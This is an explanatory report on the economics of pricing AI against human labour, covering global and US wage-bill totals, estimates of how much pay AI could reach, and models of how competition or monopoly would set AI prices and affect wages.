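# Whether AI could be priced like the workers it replaces and take a large share of total payroll

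## What it would mean for AI to cost as much as a worker

Employers around the world pay their workers roughly $60 trillion a year. Since 2025, several AI companies and some investors have used that figure as the size of the market for AI. Firms bought earlier business software, which made workers more productive, from modest technology budgets. An AI system that does a job from start to finish would compete for the much larger sum spent on salaries. The share AI sellers could collect depends on how much paid work their systems take over and how close their prices stay to the cost of employing a person.

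### The wage bill as a market

The payroll, or wage bill, of a firm, a country or the world is everything its workers earn in a year. When the start-up Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI, launched in April 2025, it treated payroll as its potential market. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, put American payroll at around $18 trillion and the world's at around $60 trillion, and called the market potential "absurdly large". They did not say whether the figures include benefits or the earnings of the self-employed, either of which could change the total by trillions.

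Larger companies followed. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in the prospectus for its share sale in May 2026. AI made up $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications (Lichtenberg 2026, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*). In August, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would tell investors its market exceeds $30 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture investor, told Nolan that if Claude replaces the work people do end to end, its market is the labour market for that work.

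A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every sale in its market, so none of these numbers is a forecast. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion a year in revenue by the end of the decade. Sceptics still think the big numbers are misleading. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, wrote in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) that such figures have become "a gaming tool" for founders and bankers, and described a $22 trillion AI market as fiction.

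Payroll is an attractive market for AI sellers because companies spend much more on labour than on software. According to the investor Tunguz, writing in 2026, labour costs average about 12% of revenue across the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, and software costs 1% to 3%. Tunguz adds that where staff are scarce, sellers of AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) "can price at par to a person". Testing that claim about price requires some definitions.

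### The worker's cost, AI's cost and the price in between

Let w be the fully loaded cost of a worker, which is what the employer spends in a year on pay, payroll taxes, benefits and overheads. It is well above the salary. Tunguz estimates that payroll taxes and benefits alone add about 36% in California, so a worker with a salary of about $73,500 costs the employer $100,000 before overheads.

Let c be the cost of supply, meaning what the seller spends on computing and anything else needed to deliver the same year's work by AI. It excludes the cost of developing the model, because that cost does not grow with each additional customer. Let p be the price the buyer pays for that year's work. Sellers mostly charge by subscription or by usage, so finding p requires estimating how much usage it takes to do what one person did.

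Two ratios describe where the price sits. The **price ratio**, p/w, compares the AI price with the worker's cost. The **capture rate** is the part of the gap between w and c that the seller keeps:

capture rate = (p − c) / (w − c)

The capture rate is the share of the gap between AI's cost of supply and the worker's cost that goes to the seller. It is 0 when AI sells at its cost of supply and 1 when it sells at the cost of the worker. As an illustration, suppose a worker costs $100,000 and AI that does the same work costs $5,000 to supply. At a price of $20,000, the price ratio (AI's price divided by the worker's cost) is 20%. The seller keeps $15,000 of the $95,000 gap, a capture rate of about 16%, and the buyer keeps the other $80,000.

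Even a seller with no rivals could not always charge w, because the buyer also has to check the AI's work, set the system up and accept any difference in quality. If w is $100,000, checking takes $10,000 of a colleague's time each year and setup comes to $5,000, a buyer who finds the work equally good is indifferent between the person and the AI at $85,000, the worker-equivalent price. The worker-equivalent price can exceed w if the AI's work is better than the person's, or arrives sooner because the system runs through the night.

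Economists have a term, pass-through, for the part of a cost change that reaches prices. If a bakery's flour bill rises by ten cents a loaf and the loaf goes up by six, pass-through is 60%. The usual question concerns the seller's own costs. With AI the more interesting question is how far the *worker's* cost sets the price, and rearranging the capture rate gives the answer:

p = c + capture rate × (w − c)

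At a capture rate of 16%, a $10,000 rise in the wage w raises the AI price by about $1,600, while a $1,000 fall in AI's own cost c lowers it by about $840. Dollar for dollar, AI's own cost therefore affects the price far more than the wage does. At a capture rate of 100%, c drops out of the formula, so cheaper computing doesn't lower the buyer's price. Strictly speaking, AI is "priced like a worker" only in this extreme case.

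### From price to revenue

Market share, m, is the fraction of all paid work, by volume, that AI sellers supply. Suppose the economy needs N worker-years of work and each costs w. Payroll before AI is N × w. If AI sellers then supply a fraction m of the work at price p, they take in m × N × p. Dividing one by the other, N cancels:

AI revenue as a share of payroll = (p / w) × m

Because pay differs between jobs, each job should be weighted by its total wages. A quarter of the world's working hours is worth much more to an AI seller if those hours are in well-paid offices than if they are on farms.

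The clearest worked example comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage on extreme wealth, Amodei imagines AI companies, chip companies and perhaps application companies earning about $3 trillion a year. In a footnote, he takes the total value of labour to be $60 trillion a year, so $3 trillion is 5% of it. He writes that a company could earn that by supplying labour at 20% of the human cost with a 25% market share (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 in the notation above).

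The footnote refers to "a company", but the sentence it belongs to refers to several industries. If one company earns $3 trillion from a quarter of all work, its competitors may earn trillions more, and four such companies would do all the world's paid work for $12 trillion. A $3 trillion total for the whole sector would already include those competitors. Adding industries together also counts some money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI service, the application company pays $50 of that to a model developer, and the developer pays $25 to a chip maker. The three companies report $175 of revenue, but the identity counts only the $100 the law firm paid.

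Amodei attached the figure to a world with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. For such a world $3 trillion looks small, and the reason is the price. The same quarter of the world's work brings in very different sums depending on where p falls between the illustrative $5,000 and $100,000:

| AI price (p) | Price ratio (p/w) | Capture rate | AI revenue at m = 25% | Share of $60 trillion payroll | Saving left with buyers |
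|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (AI's cost) | 5% | 0 | $0.75 trillion | 1.25% | $14.25 trillion |
| $20,000 (Amodei's 20%) | 20% | about 16% | $3 trillion | 5% | $12 trillion |
| $100,000 (the worker's cost) | 100% | 1 | $15 trillion | 25% | nothing |

Revenue rises twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, with no change in what AI can do or how many people it replaces. In the top row, sellers earn nothing toward the cost of developing their models, and they could not keep that up for long.

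Revenue alone is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. AI could bring in $3 trillion by doing 5% of the world's work at the full cost of a worker, or by doing all of it at a twentieth of that cost. Counting the entire payroll, the largest of the addressable markets, as potential revenue assumes that AI does all the work at the full cost of a worker.

Today's revenues are far from those in any row of the table. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Four such quarters make about $67 billion, or a little over 0.1% of world payroll. Its reported $200 billion target would be a third of one percent. At Amodei's price, Anthropic would earn that by doing less than 2% of the world's work.

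Justifying current share prices would take much more revenue. Damodaran valued all AI businesses together at $5 trillion, assumed they would keep 20% of revenue as operating profit, and calculated that they would need $5 trillion a year in revenue if the market takes ten years to mature, and more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. Annual revenue of $5 trillion is about 8% of today's payroll. To earn that much, AI would have to do about 42% of all paid work if it were priced at 20% of the human cost, or 8% if it were priced at the worker's full cost. These shares are somewhat too high, since consumers and advertisers will supply part of the revenue and payroll will grow in the meantime. Still, investors at these prices are betting on a very large market share, a price well above Amodei's, or some of each.

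### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The identity is true by construction. Using it to forecast revenue requires four further assumptions, all of them open to dispute.

One condition is full substitution, meaning that a year of AI work has to remove the need for a year of human work. Jobs are bundles of tasks, and an employer who must keep someone on for the last tenth of a job saves nothing until the firm can reorganise ten such jobs into one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how strongly buyers shift from workers to AI as AI becomes relatively cheaper. Above 1, the two replace each other easily, and below 1, they mostly complement each other. Amodei's essay calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans", which implies a high elasticity. A few months later, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest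 part of a system limits its speed. Applied to work, it means the tasks left to people become the bottleneck.

The identity also assumes that wages don't fall. Its w is the worker's cost before AI arrives, but people who lose their jobs may accept less, which makes them cheaper to hire. Suppose w falls from $100,000 to $20,000 and AI sells for $20,000. AI now costs exactly as much as a worker, but at a 25% share it still earns only 5% of the old payroll. AI's revenue is therefore best compared with payroll before AI. In the most extreme 2030 scenario modelled by Anthropic's economists, as described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, output is 32% larger, unemployment is nearly 12% and labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%. If those figures share a baseline, total labour income barely changes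 even with so many people out of work, because 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 59% of the original one.

A single ratio of AI prices to wages also hides the differences in wages between countries. An AI service that costs $5,000 to supply costs 5% of a $100,000 wage but 25% of a $20,000 wage. If it is priced at $20,000 everywhere, it saves nothing for an employer who pays a worker $20,000. Much of the $60 trillion may therefore be out of reach at a price that would attract employers in California.

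The identity also holds the volume of work fixed, although Amodei notes in a footnote that demand for labour would almost certainly expand as it became cheaper. If the lower price doubled the amount of work buyers wanted, AI revenue would double at the same share and price.

The last assumption is pricing power, a seller's ability to keep its price above its cost of supply without losing customers. The arithmetic includes no reason why a seller could keep charging $20,000 for something that costs $5,000 to provide. A 75% gross margin attracts competitors, and Brunicki told Nolan that cheaper industry-specific models built on open-source systems could easily put pressure on Anthropic's share.

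### Where the price might settle

People who accept all of the definitions above still disagree about p, and their views fall into four positions.

Some expect the price of AI to settle near the cost of the worker it replaces, because buyers compare the two. Tunguz reports agents priced at 75%, 85% and even 100% of a human salary where employers cannot find staff.

Others expect competition among sellers to push the price of AI down to the cost of supplying it. The economist Brad DeLong argues this in *Is Anthropic Making Money?* His reason is that "the moats are shallow", though he admits he made the same bet against Google and Facebook and was wrong.

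A more pessimistic view for workers is that AI's price will match their wages because wages will fall. Amodei raises this possibility when he warns that human wages "may be very low" even if people still have something to offer.

The remaining position is that compute, the computing capacity AI runs on, will stay scarce enough for buyers to bid the price up towards what the work is worth to them. Much of the money would then go to whoever owns the chips and data centres.

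## How large wage bills are and how much of them AI could reach

AI sellers' potential revenue depends on the amount of paid work as well as the price they charge for a year of it. Published totals for annual pay in the United States alone range from $10.83 trillion to $18 trillion, mostly because definitions of pay differ. Only a small part of either total pays for work that people now give to AI.

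### Three ways to count what workers earn

The narrowest measure of the wage bill is wages and salaries before tax. American employees received $12.97 trillion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic income* (2026).

Compensation of employees is wages plus what employers pay on their workers' behalf, mostly for health insurance, pensions and social insurance. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), which republishes the official data, reports compensation at an annual rate of $16.49 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, including $13.59 trillion in wages. The remaining $2.90 trillion, in benefits and employer contributions, adds about 21% to the average wage, well below the 36% that Tunguz estimates for California.

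Labour income is broader still because it includes the self-employed. Their labour income is hard to measure because a plumber who owns a van and tools, for example, earns partly from working and partly from owning them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, counts only the part that comes from work. It estimates that part from household surveys, using the earnings of employees of similar age, education, occupation and industry (ILO, *Indicator*, 2023).

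None of the three measures reaches the fully loaded cost, w, because they all leave out the office, the equipment and the manager's time.

The lowest US total is $10.83 trillion, from the Chinese broker Sinolink Securities. Sinolink used pay data for 830 occupations from an official survey, according to the journalist 赵 in *AI能赚多少钱，取决于能从人类工资池里拿走多少*. The survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), shows 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 with mean pay of $69,770, for a total of $10.85 trillion. It omits the self-employed, most farm workers and household staff, as well as overtime, severance, many bonuses and all benefits.

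The survey's statisticians mostly convert hourly wages to annual ones by assuming 2,080 hours of work a year. Multiplying jobs by annual pay therefore inflates the total, because it counts a part-time waiter as earning a full-time income. Even so, Sinolink's total is about $2.1 trillion below the national accounts' figure for wages and salaries alone.

Mechanize's $18 trillion is the highest total, and its founders gave no source for it in April 2025. The official figure for employee compensation at the time was $15.0 trillion for 2024, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income* (2025). To make up the difference, the self-employed would have had to earn $3 trillion from their work, a fifth of what employees received.

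The founders may instead have multiplied a labour share of 60% by GDP, which was then about $30 trillion, though this is only a guess. The 60% share applies to national income, which is smaller than GDP, mainly because it leaves out wear and tear on buildings and machines. The Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026) puts national income at $24.2 trillion in 2024, and compensation was 62% of that. Compensation has since grown to $16.5 trillion, so the self-employed would need to earn only $1.5 trillion to bring the total to Mechanize's $18 trillion.

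Estimates of labour's share of the American economy differ partly because compensation is a little over 60% of national income but only about 50% of GDP. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports a share of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That series differs from both other measures because it covers businesses outside farming and credits the self-employed with a wage. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who doesn't think 50% is a floor, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom.

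Payroll keeps growing in dollars even as labour's share falls. The St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026) put compensation at $15.6 trillion in the second quarter of 2025. The same page, updated in September 2026, showed $16.35 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, while TrendForce's later data imply $16.23 trillion. Small errors in these totals are large next to AI's revenue. That revision of about $120 billion, for example, is larger than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its current pace.

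### The world's $60 trillion, country by country

The figure of $60 trillion for the world is about right. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world GDP at market exchange rates at $111.6 trillion in 2024 and $118.2 trillion in 2025. The ILO estimated labour's share at 52.3% in 2024, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024), and the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* gives 52.6% for 2025. Multiplying GDP by labour's share gives $58.4 trillion for 2024 and $62.2 trillion for 2025. If the share holds, the IMF's October forecast of 2026 GDP, reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), implies about $67 trillion.

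This total includes benefits and the earnings of the self-employed. Many of the self-employed are small farmers and street traders in poorer countries, who have no employer that could buy an AI service. They might buy one themselves, but that would not save anyone a salary.

The total also depends on how currencies are converted. At purchasing power parity, which values a haircut in Delhi at roughly its price in Denver, world GDP was $210 trillion in 2025, and labour's share would be about $111 trillion. The smaller total at market exchange rates is the relevant one for AI sellers, because they buy chips in dollars and have to convert the rupees they collect at those rates.

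Workers in rich countries earn a large part of the $60 trillion. Applying the world labour share of 52.6% to each economy gives a rough picture of how much:

| | GDP, 2026 | Labour income at 52.6% of GDP | Workers | Labour income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $128 trillion | $67 trillion | 3.6 billion | about $19,000 |
| United States | $32.6 trillion | $17 trillion | about 165 million | about $104,000 |
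| European Union | about $22 trillion | about $12 trillion | about 215 million | about $54,000 |
| China | $21.6 trillion | $11 trillion | about 730 million | about $15,500 |
| India | $4.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | about 600 million | about $3,600 |

India's GDP is the IMF forecast reported in *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), from the Chinese newswire 财联社. The EU's GDP and the national headcounts are round numbers, and true labour shares in many countries differ from the world average by several percentage points. The method works fairly well for the United States, where its estimate falls between employee compensation and Mechanize's figure.

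The last column shows how many workers cost less than an AI service priced relative to American pay. At Amodei's 20%, AI that replaces an average American would cost about $20,000 a year. That is slightly more than the average worker worldwide earns and more than five times the Indian average. Even if Indian workers received the country's entire GDP, they would each get less than $7,000 on average. The illustrative $5,000 cost of supplying the AI is also more than the average Indian worker earns.

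Average wages exaggerate the gap between India and the United States for office work, since a programmer in Bangalore earns several times what an Indian farm labourer does. But that programmer still costs much less than one in San Francisco, which is why many American firms already employ people in India.

A seller could charge one price everywhere, in which case most of its customers would be in rich countries. Americans and Europeans are about a tenth of the world's workers and earn a little over 40% of the pay. If AI served only them, it would have to do nearly 60% of their work to do a quarter of the world's work, weighted by pay. The seller could also charge less in poorer countries, but it would have to stop customers elsewhere from buying at the lower price, and it could not charge less than its cost of supply, c, for long. The share of world payroll within reach therefore depends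 heavily on c. If AI's cost falls from $5,000 to $500 a year, it becomes worth hiring in places where it would be too expensive today.

### From all work to the work AI does

Most paid work isn't done at a computer. The largest occupation in the United States is home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million jobs, followed by retail salespeople and fast-food workers, with 3.9 million each. Software alone can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient out of bed. But these jobs pay badly, and eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than the average wage.

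Desk workers receive a large share of total pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, managers hold 11.1 million jobs at a mean of $145,260, and business and financial staff hold 10.5 million at $95,230. Together they have 14% of the jobs and 24% of the pay. Adding computing and office support, whose total pay can be inferred from Sinolink's figures, brings desk work to roughly $4.1 trillion, or 38% of the pay in the survey. This boundary is crude because managers spend much of their time in meetings, while nurses and teachers do hours of paperwork on a computer.

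Researchers avoid that problem by listing the tasks in each occupation and judging which ones AI could help with. They call the result the occupation's exposure to AI. The ILO's *World Economic and Social Outlook* (2025) finds that nearly one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 7.5% are in occupations with high exposure, where AI could automate most tasks.

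Sinolink combined two such measures with the American pay data. The wider one comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, who asked in 2023 whether a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. By that measure, $5.68 trillion of American pay (52% of Sinolink's total) and 68 million workers are exposed. The exposed pay is more than all the pay in the desk occupations, so at least $1.5 trillion of it must go to people in other jobs, such as nurses and teachers, for the paperwork they do.

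A task can count as exposed even if a person still has to spend half as long on it as before. If AI only halved the time needed for every exposed task, employers could save at most about $2.8 trillion in pay.

Sinolink's narrower measure, observed exposure, comes from Anthropic and reflects what people use its models for. On this measure, $1.45 trillion of pay (13.4% of the total) and 18 million workers are exposed. The observed figure is about a quarter of the theoretical one, and the gap differs by field. In computing and mathematics, theoretical exposure is 87.6% and observed exposure is 35.3%. Law has a theoretical exposure of 78% but is not among the top three fields in actual use, which are computing, office support and sales. 赵 reports Sinolink's explanation that lawyers are personally responsible for their work and have to judge strategy and weigh competing interests, while programmers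 have well-defined tasks and find out quickly whether the code works.

Office support has the most observed exposure in dollars, at $290 billion, followed by business and finance at $247 billion, management at $222 billion, computing at $215 billion and sales at $200 billion. These five groups account for about four-fifths of the total. The measure is based on one company's customers, so it probably overstates exposure in fields where Claude is popular, especially programming, and understates it in fields where people prefer a competitor.

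Researchers at MIT reached a similar total in late 2025 by a different method, comparing the skills each occupation uses with the skills existing AI tools have and weighting the overlap by wages. HR Brew's *Will employing AI instead of humans really help companies’ bottom lines?* reports the result as 11.7% of the tasks people do, equivalent to $1.2 trillion in annual wages. It adds that computing and technology, where AI adoption is most visible, makes up only 2.2% "of those wages". That figure makes much more sense as a share of all American pay. It would then be a little over $200 billion, close to Sinolink's figure for computing, whereas 2.2% of $1.2 trillion is only $26 billion.

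Sinolink's theoretical estimate is nearly five times the MIT one, though both describe what AI can do. The MIT researchers looked at tools that already existed, whereas Eloundou and colleagues also counted what better software around the model would make possible. An article for the World Economic Forum (2026) puts the American labour value that AI could affect at $4.5 trillion. Its exposure scores are rising by 9% a year, while the original analysis expected 2%, so any estimate from 2025 is probably too low by now.

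### Why exposed pay is not revenue

Sinolink calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion was only 3.2% of the $1.45 trillion of observed exposure. This share is misleading because it compares worldwide revenue with American pay. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from the United States, the comparable share would be 1.6%. The 3.2% figure is appealing to investors because it suggests that revenue could grow thirtyfold without any improvement in AI.

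The larger problem is the price. Sinolink calls the $1.45 trillion an ideal upper limit and allows that an employer might replace $100,000 of labour with $10,000 of AI. A price ratio of 10% turns every exposure estimate into a much smaller market, even if AI did all of the exposed work:

| Estimate for the US | What counts as exposed | Exposed pay | Revenue at a tenth of that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
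| Sinolink, theoretical | AI could halve the time a task takes | $5.68 trillion | $568 billion |
| World Economic Forum article | AI could affect the work | $4.5 trillion | $450 billion |
| Sinolink, observed | People already use AI for the task | $1.45 trillion | $145 billion |
| MIT | Existing AI tools have the skill | $1.2 trillion | $120 billion |

Anthropic's $47 billion in revenue is 32% of the $145 billion pool, and its pace in the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion a year, is 46%. One company with strong competitors is unlikely to have nearly half the market already, so something in the calculation must be wrong. Some of the revenue comes from abroad. Sinolink's pay data also leave out benefits, and if 13.4% of total compensation is exposed, the pool at a tenth of the cost grows to about $220 billion. Buyers may also be paying more than a tenth of the worker's cost, or using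 AI for work that nobody was paid to do before. In the last case, AI revenue can grow well past the pool without reducing anyone's salary.

Extending the calculation to the whole world gives a much larger but unreliable figure. If 13.4% of the 2025 world payroll were exposed, the exposed wages would total $8.3 trillion, and AI priced at a tenth of those wages would cost $830 billion. But the ILO's figures suggest that exposure is lower outside rich countries, and a tenth of an Indian salary would not cover the cost of running the AI.

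In October 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey put the value of cost-effective AI use at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). Its model covers the tasks in 831 occupations, broken down by region and industry, and compares the cost of labour, including benefits and overheads, with the cost of using AI and having people check and redo its work. Financial services has the largest share, $530 billion, followed by education with $410 billion. The total is about 4% of world payroll and less than the $3 trillion of revenue in Amodei's example, though Amodei had much more capable AI in mind.

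When McKinsey raised AI costs by 30% to test the model, the value fell by 34%, from $2.52 trillion to $1.67 trillion. This means that AI is not much cheaper than people for a large part of the work. If the $2.52 trillion counts savings after paying for AI, a 30% increase can reduce those savings by at most 30% of the original AI bill. The $850 billion drop therefore implies an AI bill of at least $2.8 trillion, more than half the cost of people doing the same tasks. If the $2.52 trillion instead counts the full labour cost of every task where AI is cheaper, a third of it lies in tasks where AI already costs more than three-quarters as much as a person. Neither interpretation fits well with Sinolink's estimate of $10,000 of AI for $100,000 of labour, and human checking and rework may account for much of the difference.

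McKinsey's figure leaves out what firms spend on infrastructure, training and reorganisation, and it doesn't show how the gains would be split among AI sellers, their customers and workers. McKinsey also estimates that investment in AI infrastructure could reach $7 trillion by 2030, which would take about $760 billion a year in profit to justify. If that profit had to come from the value McKinsey modelled, investors would need 30% of that value, or 46% if AI costs were 30% higher.

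## The case that AI will be priced close to the worker it replaces

Sinolink assumes that employers would spend $10,000 on AI for every $100,000 of labour it replaces, which would save them 90% of the wages. Most employers would switch for a much smaller saving. A firm choosing between an AI service and a worker compares what each would cost it, not what the service costs the seller to run. A seller without close rivals can therefore charge just under what a worker would cost for the same work and keep nearly all of the saving.

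Tunguz, who invests in software companies, thinks AI is already priced close to the worker it replaces. Tunguz reports agents priced at 75%, 85% and 100% of a salary, and writes that where staff are scarce there is for now "no pricing competition on a per-agent basis". With payroll taxes and benefits counted at Tunguz's California rates, those prices are about 55%, 63% and 74% of what the worker costs the employer. Tunguz names no seller or buyer, and investors in software companies gain if buyers accept prices like these.

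### The most a buyer would pay

Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and an AI service can do the same job. A colleague spends $20,000 worth of time checking the AI's work, setup comes to $5,000 a year, and the AI's extra mistakes cost the firm another $5,000. The most the firm would pay for the service is

$100,000 − $20,000 − $5,000 − $5,000 = $70,000

At that price the price ratio is 70%. If the service costs $5,000 to supply, the capture rate is 68%. It can't go any higher in this example, because the buyer has to spend $30,000 of the worker's cost on making the AI usable. If AI did a quarter of the world's work, sellers charging 70% of the worker's cost would earn $10.5 trillion a year, compared with $3 trillion at Amodei's 20%. A real seller would have to charge a little less than this maximum, since few managers would reorganise a department without saving money.

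The ceiling moves a long way when the details of the job change:

| Change to the example | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|
| None | $70,000 |
| A more reliable AI needs only $5,000 of checking | $85,000 |
| The AI's work is better or faster, and earns the firm an extra $15,000 | $85,000 |
| The job is a night shift, for which people cost 20% more | $90,000 |
| Nobody will take the job, and leaving it empty loses the firm $140,000 a year | $110,000 |
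| Mistakes cost $25,000 instead of $5,000 | $50,000 |
| A remote worker abroad would do the job equally well for $50,000 | $20,000 |

Tunguz's reports best fit the case of a job that an employer can't fill. A clinic that can't find a billing clerk compares the AI with the income it loses while the job is empty, which can be far more than the clerk's pay. Tunguz also lists agents' ability to work 24 hours a day as an attraction, but long hours alone raise the price of the system much more than the price per job. If one agent replaces three people, the buyer would pay up to $220,000 for it, or about $73,000 for each person replaced. That is about $3,000 more per person than if the agent replaced only one, because the setup cost is spread over three jobs. The buyer will pay much more per job only if it needs the work done at night, or sooner than people could do it.

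Each dollar a buyer saves on checking a model's work raises the price ceiling by a dollar, so a developer whose model needs less checking can charge more even if wages and its own costs stay the same. This gives sellers a good reason to compete on quality. Today's ceilings reflect a lot of human checking, so they probably understate later ones.

The most a firm would pay for AI is much lower when the AI helps workers instead of replacing them. Tunguz says such a sale captures only "the marginal hire", the next person the firm would otherwise have hired. If AI lets a team of ten do the work of eleven, the firm avoids one $100,000 hire, so it would pay at most $10,000 per team member, less the cost of any checking and setup.

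### Charging by the value of the work

Developers mostly sell AI by the token, a fragment of a word. A token costs about the same to produce whatever the buyer does with it, but its value to buyers varies enormously. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei contrasted telling someone to restart a broken Mac, which might be worth a few cents, with telling a drug company how to improve a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. He expects sellers to find ways to charge for the difference, including "pay for results" and payment by the hour, as for labour.

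OpenAI has argued for pricing by value since at least 2024. According to The Star's *OpenAI CFO thinks business users will pay thousands monthly for AI tools* (2024), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, thought it reasonable to eventually charge businesses thousands of dollars a month, and gave the example of lawyers with a "paralegal at their fingertips". OpenAI had reportedly discussed a price of $2,000 a month, which over a year would be about a quarter of the cost of a worker who costs $100,000 a year. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that licences and outcome-based pricing would let OpenAI "share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery and finance. By July 2026 she was urging companies to judge AI by the value of the work it completes. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) pointed out that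 OpenAI has some of the most expensive models, which gives it an incentive to steer buyers away from comparing sticker prices.

Charging per task lets buyers compare the price of AI directly with the cost of labour. A claims handler who costs $100,000 and settles 5,000 claims a year costs the insurer $20 a claim. After allowing for the checking, setup and errors in the example above, the insurer would pay up to $14 for each claim the AI settles. A quote of $12 looks cheap beside the $20, and the insurer has little reason to ask what the computing cost.

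If the seller charges only for work that succeeds, it takes on some of the risk. If it agrees to cover all $5,000 of errors, the most the buyer would pay rises to $75,000, and the seller comes out ahead if it can prevent the errors for less than $5,000. OpenAI has reportedly begun to let a few large customers pay only for successful work, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, though the prices are unknown.

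Buyers seem to have room to pay more. The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* reports that some are willing to pay double or triple for AI services. But if their current bills are small, triple the price may still be far below the wage of the worker AI would replace.

The harder problem for a seller is that ceilings differ from buyer to buyer. Suppose they are spread evenly from $70,000 down to nothing and the service costs $5,000 to supply. A monopolist that had to charge everyone the same price would make the most profit at $37,500, and more than half of buyers would turn it down. If it could charge each buyer that buyer's ceiling, it would serve everyone whose ceiling is above $5,000. The average price would still be $37,500, but the seller would have twice as many customers and twice the profit.

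Even a monopolist earns worker-level prices only from the buyers who value AI most. To charge those prices, it has to separate these buyers from the rest, for example by negotiating with large accounts one at a time, charging more for stronger models or setting a different price for each kind of task. It also has to stop customers who pay the price for claims work from using the same model to review contracts.

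Amodei doesn't expect a monopoly. He told Patel that the cost of entry would leave three or perhaps four main sellers, as in cloud computing, with profit margins that are "not astronomical, but they're not zero". He had in mind the Cournot model, in which each seller decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' supply as given. For the evenly spread buyers above, the model gives a price of $21,250 with three equal sellers and $18,000 with four. Those prices are close to the 20% of the human cost that Amodei assumed in his essay, although he didn't derive it this way. But the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers offering the best combinations of quality and price, six more than three years earlier. With eight sellers, the model gives about $12,200.

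Patel objected in the interview that a developer's margin "is limited by how good the alternative is". The alternative is a worker only while no other AI does the job nearly as well.

### What a monopoly price does to output and wages

The most a firm will pay for AI depends on wages, which fall if enough other firms replace their workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model the consequences for a country that buys its AI from abroad. The economy has two sectors, and AI is useful in only one. Firms in that sector need both skilled and unskilled workers without AI, but only skilled workers with it. The supplier can charge each firm an access fee as well as a price per unit of use, much as developers now combine subscriptions with usage bills. The price can lie anywhere between the competitive level and the monopoly level.

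Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest fees at which firms still choose AI over workers. Suppose that AI replaces two hours of unskilled work, at $20 an hour, in each unit of output. A firm that adopted AI alone would pay up to $40 per unit for it. But once all its rivals have adopted AI, the displaced workers crowd into another sector and their wage drops, say to $15, so the firm would pay no more than $30. Even a supplier that charges the full cost of the worker at the new wage therefore collects only three-quarters of the wages that AI replaced.

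An access fee lowers the limit further:

highest usage fee = D × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − S

Here D is the labour cost per unit without AI, S is the labour cost per unit with it, F is the firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. When F is $100,000 and σ is 5, an access fee of $25,000 lowers the highest usage fee from $30 to about $25.70. The supplier can collect through either fee, so if a regulator caps one, the supplier raises the other.

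In the model, a monopolist usually raises its fee all the way to the frontier, because customers spend a fixed share of their income on the sector's products. When the fee rises, they buy fewer units but spend as much as before, and a larger part of that spending goes to the AI supplier. Only a fall in national income works against this gain. If customers instead cut their spending sharply when prices rose, the supplier would earn more by stopping short of the frontier.

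The following figures come from applying that spending rule to the example, assuming that half of all spending goes to the sector that can use AI and that skilled wages, national income and the other sector's prices don't change.

| | Before AI | AI at a fee of $5 | AI at a fee of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit | $90 | $55 | $80 |
| Output of the sector | 100 | 164 | 113 |
| AI's share of production costs | none | 9% | 38% |
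| Unskilled hourly wage | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| What that wage buys | 100 | 96 | 80 |

Displaced workers lose a quarter of their pay whether the fee is $5 or $30. At $5, cheaper goods make up for most of that loss, but at $30 goods are hardly any cheaper. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because AI's arrival hurts the displaced workers and its high price hurts them again. A higher fee doesn't bring their jobs back, because each firm either uses AI or doesn't, and all of them use it at any fee up to the frontier.

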